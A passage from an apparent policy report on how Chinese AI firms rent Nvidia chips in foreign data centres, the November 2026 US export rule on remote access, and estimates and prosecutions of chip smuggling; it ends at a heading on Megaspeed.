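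Some rentals were still illegal. According to Caijing, a firm broke US law if it hid behind a shell company, gave the provider false documents or secretly moved the chips to China. Caijing also lists unlicensed rentals by organisations on the Entity List or the US Treasury's sanctions list as illegal, though the law on these renters may have been less clear. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds, and describes such rentals as legal.

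BIS could have acted sooner by attaching conditions to its licences for chips going to foreign data centres. Tan suggests that it held back partly for strategic reasons. Rentals earned money for American companies, and Washington could use the threat of stopping them as leverage only once. Rentals may also have let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers were doing, because US law lets the government collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese firms preferred to rent in third countries.

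In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate, where an earlier version had stalled. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by a lobbying group, describes the bill as extending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cloud services. Even supporters of tighter controls therefore thought that the existing act did not fully cover these services.

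### Who owns the chips

Chinese firms have used several kinds of contract, which differ mainly in who buys the chips and who loses money if the customer leaves.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | What the Chinese firm pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre built for one tenant | the tenant, or a company that rents them to the tenant | space, electricity and cooling | ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia |
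| Lease from a cloud provider | the cloud provider | a reserved number of chips for a fixed term | Tencent's plan with Oracle |
| Local company that buys for a client | the local company | use of the chips, usually for years | ByteDance's plan with Aolani Cloud |
| Access through a reseller | a third company | use of the chips, plus the reseller's margin | possibly Moonshot AI in South-East Asia |
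| Hosting for a share of revenue | the cloud provider | nothing in advance; it gives up part of the income | Moonshot AI with Amazon |

A developer that builds a data centre for one tenant usually supplies the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the servers. A Chinese tenant that wants to use restricted chips, however, needs another company to own them. The building is still valuable to the tenant because electricity and space for large clusters take years to arrange.

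A local company that buys chips for one client takes a large risk. If the client leaves, the company still has to pay for chips that lose value quickly, so it will want a long contract or money in advance. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

Resellers rent computing capacity from its owners and rent it out to others. This suits a small developer that needs a cluster for a few months, but the customer may not know who owns the chips or how the owner got them. Investigators have similar difficulty with local companies that buy chips. US officials have looked into one such buyer, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, over possible evasion of the controls.

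### ByteDance and Alibaba in Malaysia

ByteDance was early to seek computing capacity abroad. The first phase of MY06, a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, opened in October 2022 with ByteDance as its main tenant, according to Huxiu. Bridge Data Centres developed the site, which has a planned capacity of 110 megawatts. BIS also issued its first chip rule in October 2022, but a data centre takes far longer than a few weeks to build, so ByteDance cannot have chosen the site in response to the rule. It also had an ordinary reason to want capacity there, since TikTok's users are outside China.

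Johor has since become one of the region's main data-centre hubs. Companies had contracted for less than 400 megawatts there at the end of 2023 and more than 2,300 by the summer of 2026, according to Structure Research figures cited by Caijing. Much of this capacity serves customers who are not Chinese or do not need AI chips, so the total only roughly indicates how much room Chinese firms had to expand.

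Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to install about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip including its share of the servers and network. ByteDance wanted it for research outside China and for customers worldwide.

Those chips, which ByteDance could get through one foreign supplier, would have the 16-bit speed of about 82,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates almost exactly the same speed for Huawei's whole data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites.

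ByteDance has spread its foreign capacity beyond Malaysia. It accounted for nearly 75% of the 2025 sales of Nscale, a British cloud company, according to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026). In Brazil, the developer Omnia is building a large data centre for ByteDance near the port of Pecém. Omnia plans to open the first part in the third quarter of 2027 and has signed 20-year contracts for renewable electricity.

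Alibaba builds data centres abroad as a cloud company with its own foreign customers. It opened two in Johor in June 2026, bringing its total in Malaysia to five. In September it said it would enter Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands within a year and expand in Malaysia, Germany, France and the United Arab Emirates. Huxiu cautions that nobody can work out the number of AI chips from this list, because most cloud data centres also run ordinary websites and company software.

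The evidence that Alibaba rents advanced chips is better. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. In the Korean news report *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, 정 (2026) names DAMAC, a company from the United Arab Emirates, as one of Alibaba's reported suppliers. DAMAC cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the November rule took effect.

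### Reported deals by Tencent and smaller firms

The table shows the reported deals in H100-equivalents, based on 16-bit speed. INF Tech's Blackwells are assumed to be about as fast as B200s, and Oracle's chips are assumed to be between an H100 and a B200 in speed.

| Firm | Place | Chips | H100-equivalents | Date of report or deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwells | 5,000 | November 2025 |
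| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 | December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia, with Aolani Cloud | about 36,000 B200s | 82,000 | March 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Thailand, according to a US official | GB300s, number unknown | unknown | July 2026 |
| Tencent | South-East Asia, with Oracle | about 100,000, type undisclosed | 100,000 to 230,000 | October 2026; dropped by early November |

INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up, used the chips it rented in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science. Tan argues that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt a leading model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That may be true of the largest models of 2026, but at the same efficiency, INF Tech's cluster could repeat the two-month training run of DeepSeek-V3, one of the leading models of late 2024, in about 22 days.

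Tencent's Japanese deal was worth $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip. Its supplier was a local cloud provider.

Moonshot's arrangements are harder to establish. In July 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company could get Blackwell capacity through South-East Asian channels. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had trained its model in Thailand on a cluster of GB300s, a newer type of Blackwell. He called this an attempt to get around the export controls. Renting in Thailand did not in itself break the controls. A violation would also have required something else, such as false statements to the chip supplier.

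The accusation followed the release of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion weights that came close to the best American models in several tests. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within weeks BIS was studying how Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips abroad.

### Letting a foreign cloud serve the model

Independent developers can also let a foreign cloud company run their finished models. In September 2026 Moonshot confirmed that Kimi K3 was available on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models, and that the two companies share the revenue. On 16 September Zhipu announced similar agreements with several large cloud companies outside China. The cloud companies supply chips and find customers, and Zhipu supplies its GLM models.

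A developer that shares revenue does not have to guess how many chips it will need or pay for idle ones, but it gives up part of its income from every answer. Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, has a further reason to prefer this arrangement. If Caijing's reading of the law is right, Zhipu would have needed a licence to rent controlled chips in its own name.

Hosting does little for training directly, but it can free chips for training, because Moonshot's own servers don't have to handle the foreign customers whom Amazon serves. Hosting also helps Chinese models win users abroad. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and clouds give these models a platform on which to spread.

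### The price of Tencent's Oracle lease

Tencent's plan with the American cloud company Oracle was the largest of the reported deals. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent would pay about $7 billion to lease about 100,000 advanced chips for five years in several South-East Asian data centres. That was ten times the number of H200s it had received in mainland China. Tencent's executives said the company would use new computing power first to train larger Hunyuan models, then to run them, and that Tencent Cloud could later rent some of it out.

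The price of one chip for one hour is:

price per chip-hour = total price / (number of chips × years × 8,760 hours a year)

The Oracle lease works out to about $1.60 per chip per hour ($7 billion / (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours per year)). Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, puts the hourly cost 43% below the standard rate for an H100, which implies a standard rate of about $2.80.

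The lease would be more expensive than it looks for two reasons. First, Tencent was to pay about 30%, or $2.1 billion, upfront. If it could otherwise earn 8% a year on that money, the lease would cost the same as paying about $1.70 an hour in equal installments. Second, the calculation is based on all the chips being available from the first day. If they arrived evenly over the first two years, Tencent would have each one for four years on average, and the price would be $2.00 an hour.

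Some discount is normal for a customer that commits to five years and pays in advance, because the standard rate has to cover the risk that a chip will sit idle. Oracle also needed cash, since its spending on data centres had exceeded its income for several quarters. The advance payment would have helped it pay for the equipment (Patrizio, 2026, *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*).

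Even so, $70,000 per chip over five years is surprisingly low for new chips. The hardware in ByteDance's plan with Aolani would cost about $69,000 per B200. If Oracle had supplied B200s at a similar cost, it would have had almost nothing left for buildings, electricity and profit. Oracle may have meant to supply cheaper chips, perhaps including some from AMD, which it also rents out. The $7 billion may also not include everything Tencent would have paid. Neither company named the chips, so the low hourly rate is not good evidence that Chinese firms could rent Blackwells cheaply.

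The Japanese deal allows a partial check. Tencent pays $1.83 an hour for each B200 if the deal runs for five years, or $3.04 if it runs for three.

According to Stan's *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 4 November that Oracle had cancelled Tencent's lease of AI chips under pressure from the Trump administration. Accounts differ on how far the deal had gone. TechNode's *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (2026) describes an existing five-year agreement, while EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) calls it a proposal. Dina had earlier reported that Tencent signed it this year. When Tencent's cash flow turned negative in the second quarter, its finance chief partly blamed prepayments for computing power, but those payments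 could have gone to any supplier.

The US government stopped the deal two weeks before it had a rule against such leases. It could do so because Oracle is an American company with many reasons to stay on good terms with the government. The same pressure would probably have worked less well on a Malaysian company leasing out computing capacity, although one that wanted more Nvidia chips would also have to care about US officials' views.

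Tencent also faced pressure at home. A person familiar with the plan told EconoTimes that senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, visited the company to ask for stronger support for Chinese chip makers. Beijing cannot block a lease in Malaysia at the border, as it did with the H200, but officials can still tell a company based in Shenzhen what they want.

### Moving data and serving users from a distance

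A firm that trains a model abroad first has to get its data there. The time this takes is:

transfer time = 8 × number of bytes / link speed in bits per second

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 59 terabytes of text, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry in about 13 hours. The same link could carry the trained model's 671 billion weights, at one byte each, back to China in nine minutes.

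Video is far bulkier, and sending five petabytes of it, enough for a large video model, would take 46 days over that link. A firm with that much data would need to use a faster connection or send the files on disks by plane.

Whether distance also slows the training itself is disputed. ChinaTalk argued in a post on China's computing power that network delay probably rules out large training runs on remote chips. A reader replied that delay between China and a foreign data centre should not matter for training. That is correct when the whole run takes place in one data centre, because the chips exchange results with each other there, thousands of times an hour, while the engineers in China only start the run and monitor it.

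Delay matters if a firm trains one model in two countries at once. An H800 exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second, about 320 times as fast as a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Rented chips in scattered sites are therefore less useful for training than the same number in one building. Oracle would have spread Tencent's 100,000 chips over several data centres, so Tencent could not easily have used them all for a single training run.

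Users in China would hardly notice the added delay if a model ran in South-East Asia. A signal takes 32.7 milliseconds to travel from Shantou, in southern China, to Singapore and back, according to *"Experts" wrong again*, a blog post by the commentator kdwalmsley. DeepSeek's users wait a median of 277 milliseconds for the first token from its Ascend chips. The trip to Singapore and back would lengthen that wait by about 12% but would not slow the tokens that follow. An AI agent that contacts the model a hundred times during a task would wait about three seconds longer in total.

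Chinese law is a bigger obstacle to using computing capacity abroad. China's internet regulator requires a security assessment before a company sends the personal data of more than a million people abroad. Companies can easily export public web text, but not records of what Chinese users typed. Serving those users from Malaysia would mean constantly sending their messages out of the country. WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, has about 1.4 billion users, so Tencent has little choice but to run its new WeChat assistant in China.

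Many firms have settled on a compromise that people in the data-centre business described to Caijing as "train abroad, serve at home". They rent Nvidia chips in South-East Asia for training, then bring the model weights back to run on whatever chips they have in China. This arrangement fits the law, and it also suits the hardware, because Ascends and H20s are better at serving models than at training them. It works less well for developers that improve their models with private conversations, because they have to do that training in China or remove the personal data first.

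### How much capacity Chinese firms rent

The most widely cited estimate is the Institute for Progress's October 2026 forecast, reported by ABC News, that remote access could supply roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The figures below are in H100-equivalents.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1.0 million | 2.8 million | 180% |
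| All other sources | 3.6 million | 6.0 million | 67% |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million | 91% |
| Share from remote access | 22% | 32% | |

According to ServerNews, the institute added together Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity in foreign clouds. It then projected each forward, assuming existing trends would continue. 정 puts the current share of remote access at 24%, slightly more than the rounded figures in the table imply.

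Remote access is one of the hardest of these sources to measure. Chip makers report sales and customs offices record imports, but there is no public register of who uses a data centre in Johor. The Indonesian, Japanese and Aolani deals come to about 121,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of the institute's figure of about a million for 2026, and ByteDance may not have installed all of the Aolani chips. Even with the cancelled Oracle lease, the total would be at most 350,000. Most of the million must therefore come from deals that the press has not described in detail, such as Alibaba's rentals and ByteDance's other sites. That is plausible, since firms have no reason to publicise them, but the estimate could easily be too high or too low by several hundred thousand. The institute also campaigns for tighter limits on remote access, which a high estimate would help justify.

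ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* supports the general picture. It estimates that China had access to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world's 20 million, and that most of this came from Chinese companies' chips and remote access. Its world total is smaller than Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone, so the estimate must describe an earlier date and does not contradict the institute's 4.6 million.

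The forecast for 2027 assumed that Chinese firms could keep signing leases, so it now mainly shows what they could lose. A week before BIS changed the rules, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that the firms were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad while they still could.

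## The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the data centre will give Chinese firms a large amount of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added this requirement to the US export regulations as section 744.24. The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for data centres with no Chinese customers.

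BIS released the rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later, before collecting comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice.

The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to that scandal. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents, since the House had passed a remote-access bill in January and BIS had been studying the subject since the summer.

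The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export rules itself, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November 2026 rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting too late against Megaspeed, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

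### How many chips exceed the limit

The licence requirement applies when Chinese firms have access to more than 12 million TPP in a data centre, according to Morrison Foerster. The number of chips that reaches this limit is:

chips = 12,000,000 / TPP of one chip

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s or about 330 B200s. An operator could give a Chinese firm remote access to four of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks without a licence, but not five.

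Firms had been renting far more than this:

| Cluster | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | 1.3 billion | 108 |
| Tencent's cancelled lease of 100,000 chips from Oracle | 1.6 to 3.6 billion | 130 to 300 |

A firm that stayed within the limit could still adapt a finished model, run experiments or serve a modest number of users, but it would train a large model too slowly to keep up with the leading developers. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, 2.7 times the limit of 758. With 758 chips, the same training would have taken about five months instead of two.

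The rule covers any firm with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. ByteDance therefore cannot avoid it by leasing through a subsidiary in Singapore. It cannot avoid the rule by renting through a reseller either, because the limit includes indirect access.

BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, so it is unclear whether operators must add up the computing power they rent to all their Chinese customers. If ten Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from the same data centre, they would have 15.8 million TPP together, which is over the limit, but only 1.6 million each. Small developers would have a much harder time finding a data centre that will rent to them if BIS counts customers together.

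Operators need no licence under section 744.24 for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show the users of online shops and social media. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exemption is valuable to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system to choose each user's videos.

### Linked data centres and changes of use

When applying the limit, an operator has to add up a customer's chips across all "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as a whole. If a Chinese firm rents 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, its total is 14.2 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. The operator would not need one if the sites were unlinked, because each would be counted separately at 4.7 million.

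A firm could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of twenty unconnected operators, for a total of 14,000. It could not easily train one large model across so many sites, but it could serve users, because each site can run its own copy of a model. The limit therefore hinders large training runs much more than inference.

The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after their chips arrive. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 B200s for local customers and a year later rents 500 of them to Alibaba. The chips stay in Malaysia, but a new use of a chip within a foreign country can count as a transfer under US export law. The 500 chips have a combined TPP of 18 million, so the company would need a licence to rent them to Alibaba, even if it had bought them second-hand.

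How the rule applies depends on what the exporter or operator knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can be liable even if it avoided asking. BIS requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

### Ninety days for existing rentals

Data centres that were already over the limit when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions".

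The threat concerns future chip purchases, so how much it matters depends on what an operator plans to buy. A large cloud company needs Nvidia's next generation of chips to stay in business, so it has good reason to apply for a licence or drop its Chinese customers. A company that bought chips for a single Chinese client and plans no more purchases has less to lose.

BIS will decide case by case whether to license computing power for Chinese firms. On paper, this is more generous than its January 2026 policy on Chinese companies' own data centres outside China, for which its default is to refuse a licence. BIS could therefore let ByteDance lease chips in Malaysia that it would block the company from owning there. It is hard to predict whether BIS will do so, since its stated aim is to stop Chinese firms from training advanced models on American chips.

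### Five countries with a separate requirement

The second requirement depends on where the chips are going, and the 12-million limit plays no part in it.

| | Data centres serving Chinese firms | Five named countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | worldwide | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |
| Smallest amount that needs a licence | just over 12 million TPP | any advanced chip covered by the rule |
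| Main exemption | commercial recommender systems | companies with US headquarters or a US parent, if the exporter reports the shipments |

BIS chose the five countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The list closely matches where Chinese firms have rented or planned capacity: INF Tech in Indonesia, ByteDance in Malaysia and Brazil, and, according to a US official, Moonshot AI in Thailand.

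A Malaysian company now needs a licence to import even one B200 server, whoever its customers are. This closes much of the gap that the limit leaves for small, unconnected data centres, at least for new chips in these countries. Chips already there can still serve Chinese firms without a licence as long as the total stays under 12 million TPP.

Japan is not on the list, although Tencent has one of its largest known rentals there. Only the rule on data centres serving Chinese firms applies to that deal. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

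### The dispute over earlier rentals

Lawyers have questioned BIS's account of whether earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster writes that, in the rule, the agency makes "significant but contestable assertions" about data centres that Chinese firms had already used remotely. BIS also writes that exporting advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China already required a licence. Read narrowly, that requirement covers only chips delivered to a Chinese company, but a broader reading could include chips that a Malaysian company bought to rent to ByteDance.

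BIS's past advice supports the firms. In 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. Wiley concludes that the controls did not prevent such rentals before November 2026. BIS could reply that its advice covered only the service, and that a seller still needed a licence to ship chips it knew were for a Chinese firm.

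The rules for chips that Chinese companies own abroad were also unclear for a year. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it left an opening for sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The number of chips that left the United States this way is unknown. In guidance issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for such sales but let genuine data-centre operators continue using their chips "until further notice".

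The dispute makes the February deadline awkward for operators. To apply for a licence, an operator has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers, and BIS might treat the earlier rental as a violation. An operator that doesn't apply risks losing access to new chips.

### How Chinese firms reacted

On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on a call that the rule "sets everyone back in China", ABC News reported. He said firms would have less advanced computing power regardless of when they began leasing or building abroad. According to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the call, Tencent expects its next Hunyuan model to take longer because the rule affects training, but sees no effect yet on inference or cloud revenue.

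Some of Tencent's prepaid contracts for computing power have also ended. The company's prepayments in the quarter to September were about 86 billion yuan ($13 billion), according to 卫夕指北. It is unclear how much of this went to data centres abroad and how much Tencent can recover.

Lau had reason to present the damage as general, because shareholders worry less about a setback that Tencent's rivals share. But the rule hurts companies that train mainly on rented Blackwells more than those with their own chips in China. Lau also said that the American restrictions would slow AI but that Chinese suppliers would catch up, according to 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

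Alibaba said on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences. It had announced a large foreign expansion two months earlier. Alibaba's cloud business still gets much of its AI revenue from China, so a smaller foreign network would hurt its growth more than its current sales.

The Institute for Progress forecasts that Chinese firms will have 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, including rented capacity. If they kept the million they were renting at the end of 2026 but could rent no more, they would have roughly 7 million, or 20% less. If they lost all remote access, they would have roughly 6 million, or 32% less. Both estimates assume that other sources grow as forecast and that none of the rented capacity falls below the limit, so they probably overstate the effect of the rule alone.

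### Arguments over the rule

Supporters argue that the old controls were inconsistent. A model trained on B200s in Malaysia is just as capable as one trained on them in Shenzhen, so blocking only shipments to Shenzhen does little to limit what Chinese firms can train. BIS again cites the risk that models will be used for weapons design, as well as for cyber-espionage and disinformation. Firms also use large clusters to train office assistants and video generators, but BIS has little control over how others use a general model once it has let a firm train one.

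Critics doubt that BIS can enforce the rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the agency's capacity, as well as the choice of countries and the cost of compliance. Customs records and satellite images can show that a data centre has chips, but not who logs in to use them. The exemption for recommender systems makes enforcement harder. ByteDance could run TikTok's recommendations on a cluster during the day and train a language model on it at night, and only detailed records of what the cluster ran would show the difference.

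BIS makes operators do much of the checking because they know who pays to use their chips, and those who want to buy more chips have a reason not to lie. This should work fairly well for large clusters, which need a well-funded owner and years of planning. Tencent's warning about its next model suggests it expects the rule to have a real effect. BIS will find it much harder to catch a small operator that rents to a front company.

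The five-country requirement could also strain relations with friendly governments. Thailand is an American treaty ally and Singapore is a close security partner, yet their companies now need a licence that American competitors in the same city do not. Industry and US allies had already protested the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule.

Supporters can reply that the new requirement is much narrower and that the governments concerned also want to stop diversion. Tang reports that Singapore had investigated Megaspeed over possible false export declarations. Malaysia's trade ministry said that the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". But the investigation and the statement both came before BIS published the rule, so they don't show that either government accepts it.

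American companies will lose some business. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese firms to add 1.8 million H100-equivalents through remote access in 2027. At the price of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, these would have cost about $55 billion, and much of that would have gone to Nvidia. Nvidia can sell the chips elsewhere and lose little as long as other customers want more than it can make.

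The data-centre companies that planned around Chinese tenants have a bigger problem, because they may already own the buildings and chips. Nvidia could also lose sales in the longer run if Chinese firms spend the money on domestic chips instead. But Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace the lost capacity soon, so Chinese firms will probably lose computing power before Nvidia loses many sales.

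### The Remote Access Security Act and licence decisions

As of mid-November, the Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had passed only the House. Without such a law, BIS has regulated cloud services through the chips that provide them. Wiley notes that the agency has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without fully abandoning it. BIS still requires a licence only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. The act would let BIS regulate remote use directly, which could matter for chips that never leave the United States. It would also be harder to undo than a rule, which a later administration can withdraw without Congress.

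Senators are considering other bills that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips after export, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on supplying Chinese chip makers.

BIS does not appear to have announced any licence decisions under the new rule, or any amendments to it, by the end of November. Licence decisions are normally confidential, so the first sign of BIS's policy may be which foreign data centres keep their Chinese customers after 17 February.

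## Chips obtained without a licence

Smugglers have probably supplied a large share of China's AI computing power, but nobody has a reliable count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, puts the total for 2024 and 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. At the top of the range, China would have had more smuggled computing power than it bought legally or made at home.

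### The main estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced the best-known estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk later projected the CNAS figure through 2025. The table shows the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

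| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates overlap, but they only partly confirm each other, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were recent models, with Nvidia's B200 and B300 making up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

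### Why the ranges are so wide

CNAS extrapolated from cases that six news outlets had reported. Epoch AI made two separate estimates and combined them. One starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say disappeared from legitimate supply chains:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for 89% of them. Prosecutors say people at the American server maker Supermicro diverted servers with about 141,000 H100-equivalents. About 111,000 more are missing from the known data centres of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. Using the midpoints of these ranges, then subtracting 20% to allow for inaccurate reports, gives an estimate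 of about 153,000 H100-equivalents that reached China.

The result then depends almost entirely on how much smuggling goes undetected:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

These simple calculations give results close to those of Epoch AI's full simulation, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

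Epoch AI's other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, which gives a total between just under 8,000 and 1.8 million chips. Reporters can find these sellers because reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, but they can rarely check a seller's claims about volume. CNAS had the same difficulty with 132 online listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, and it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

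Customs records provide a more independent check on these estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the known cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as the two countries classifying the same goods differently. But if most of the gap is smuggling, this route alone carried between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total, and the lowest estimates are unlikely to be right.

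### Prosecutions in the United States

The Trump administration said in November 2026 that it had charged 17 defendants in six cases with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). The table lists five US cases. The values of the last three are estimates based on prices of $25,000 for an H100 and $10,000 for an A100.

| Case | Approximate value | Outcome |
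|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees and a broker | $2.5 billion | broker pleaded guilty; co-founder denies the charges |
| Owner of a California technology company | more than $300 million | arrested and indicted, October 2026 |
| Hao Global | $44 million (1,776 H100s) | plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | $40 million (about 1,600 H100s) | charged in 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | $4 million (400 A100s) | charged in 2025 |

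The Supermicro case is more than six times as large as the others combined. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the co-founder, Wally Liaw, had pleaded not guilty. The broker later pleaded guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. That plea strengthens the prosecutors' account but does not settle Liaw's part in it. The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers sold to the alleged front company. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025.

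The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced a three-count indictment. At the average price in the Supermicro case, $300 million would buy about 17,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's list of cases doesn't include these chips because it published its estimate five months before the arrest.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million. Two entries in Epoch AI's list add up to the same amount and to about 15,600 H100s.

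Journalists have found sales that no prosecutor has publicly traced. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in about three months of 2025, while the US was blocking the H20. The newspaper found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in or knew about the sales, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. The Supermicro indictment may cover some of the same chips, so adding the two sums could count them twice.

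These cases have probably disrupted some of the largest suppliers, but smuggling profits remain high compared with the resources for enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported deals, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. CNAS recommended a larger budget for BIS, payments to whistleblowers, and software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China.

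### Megaspeed

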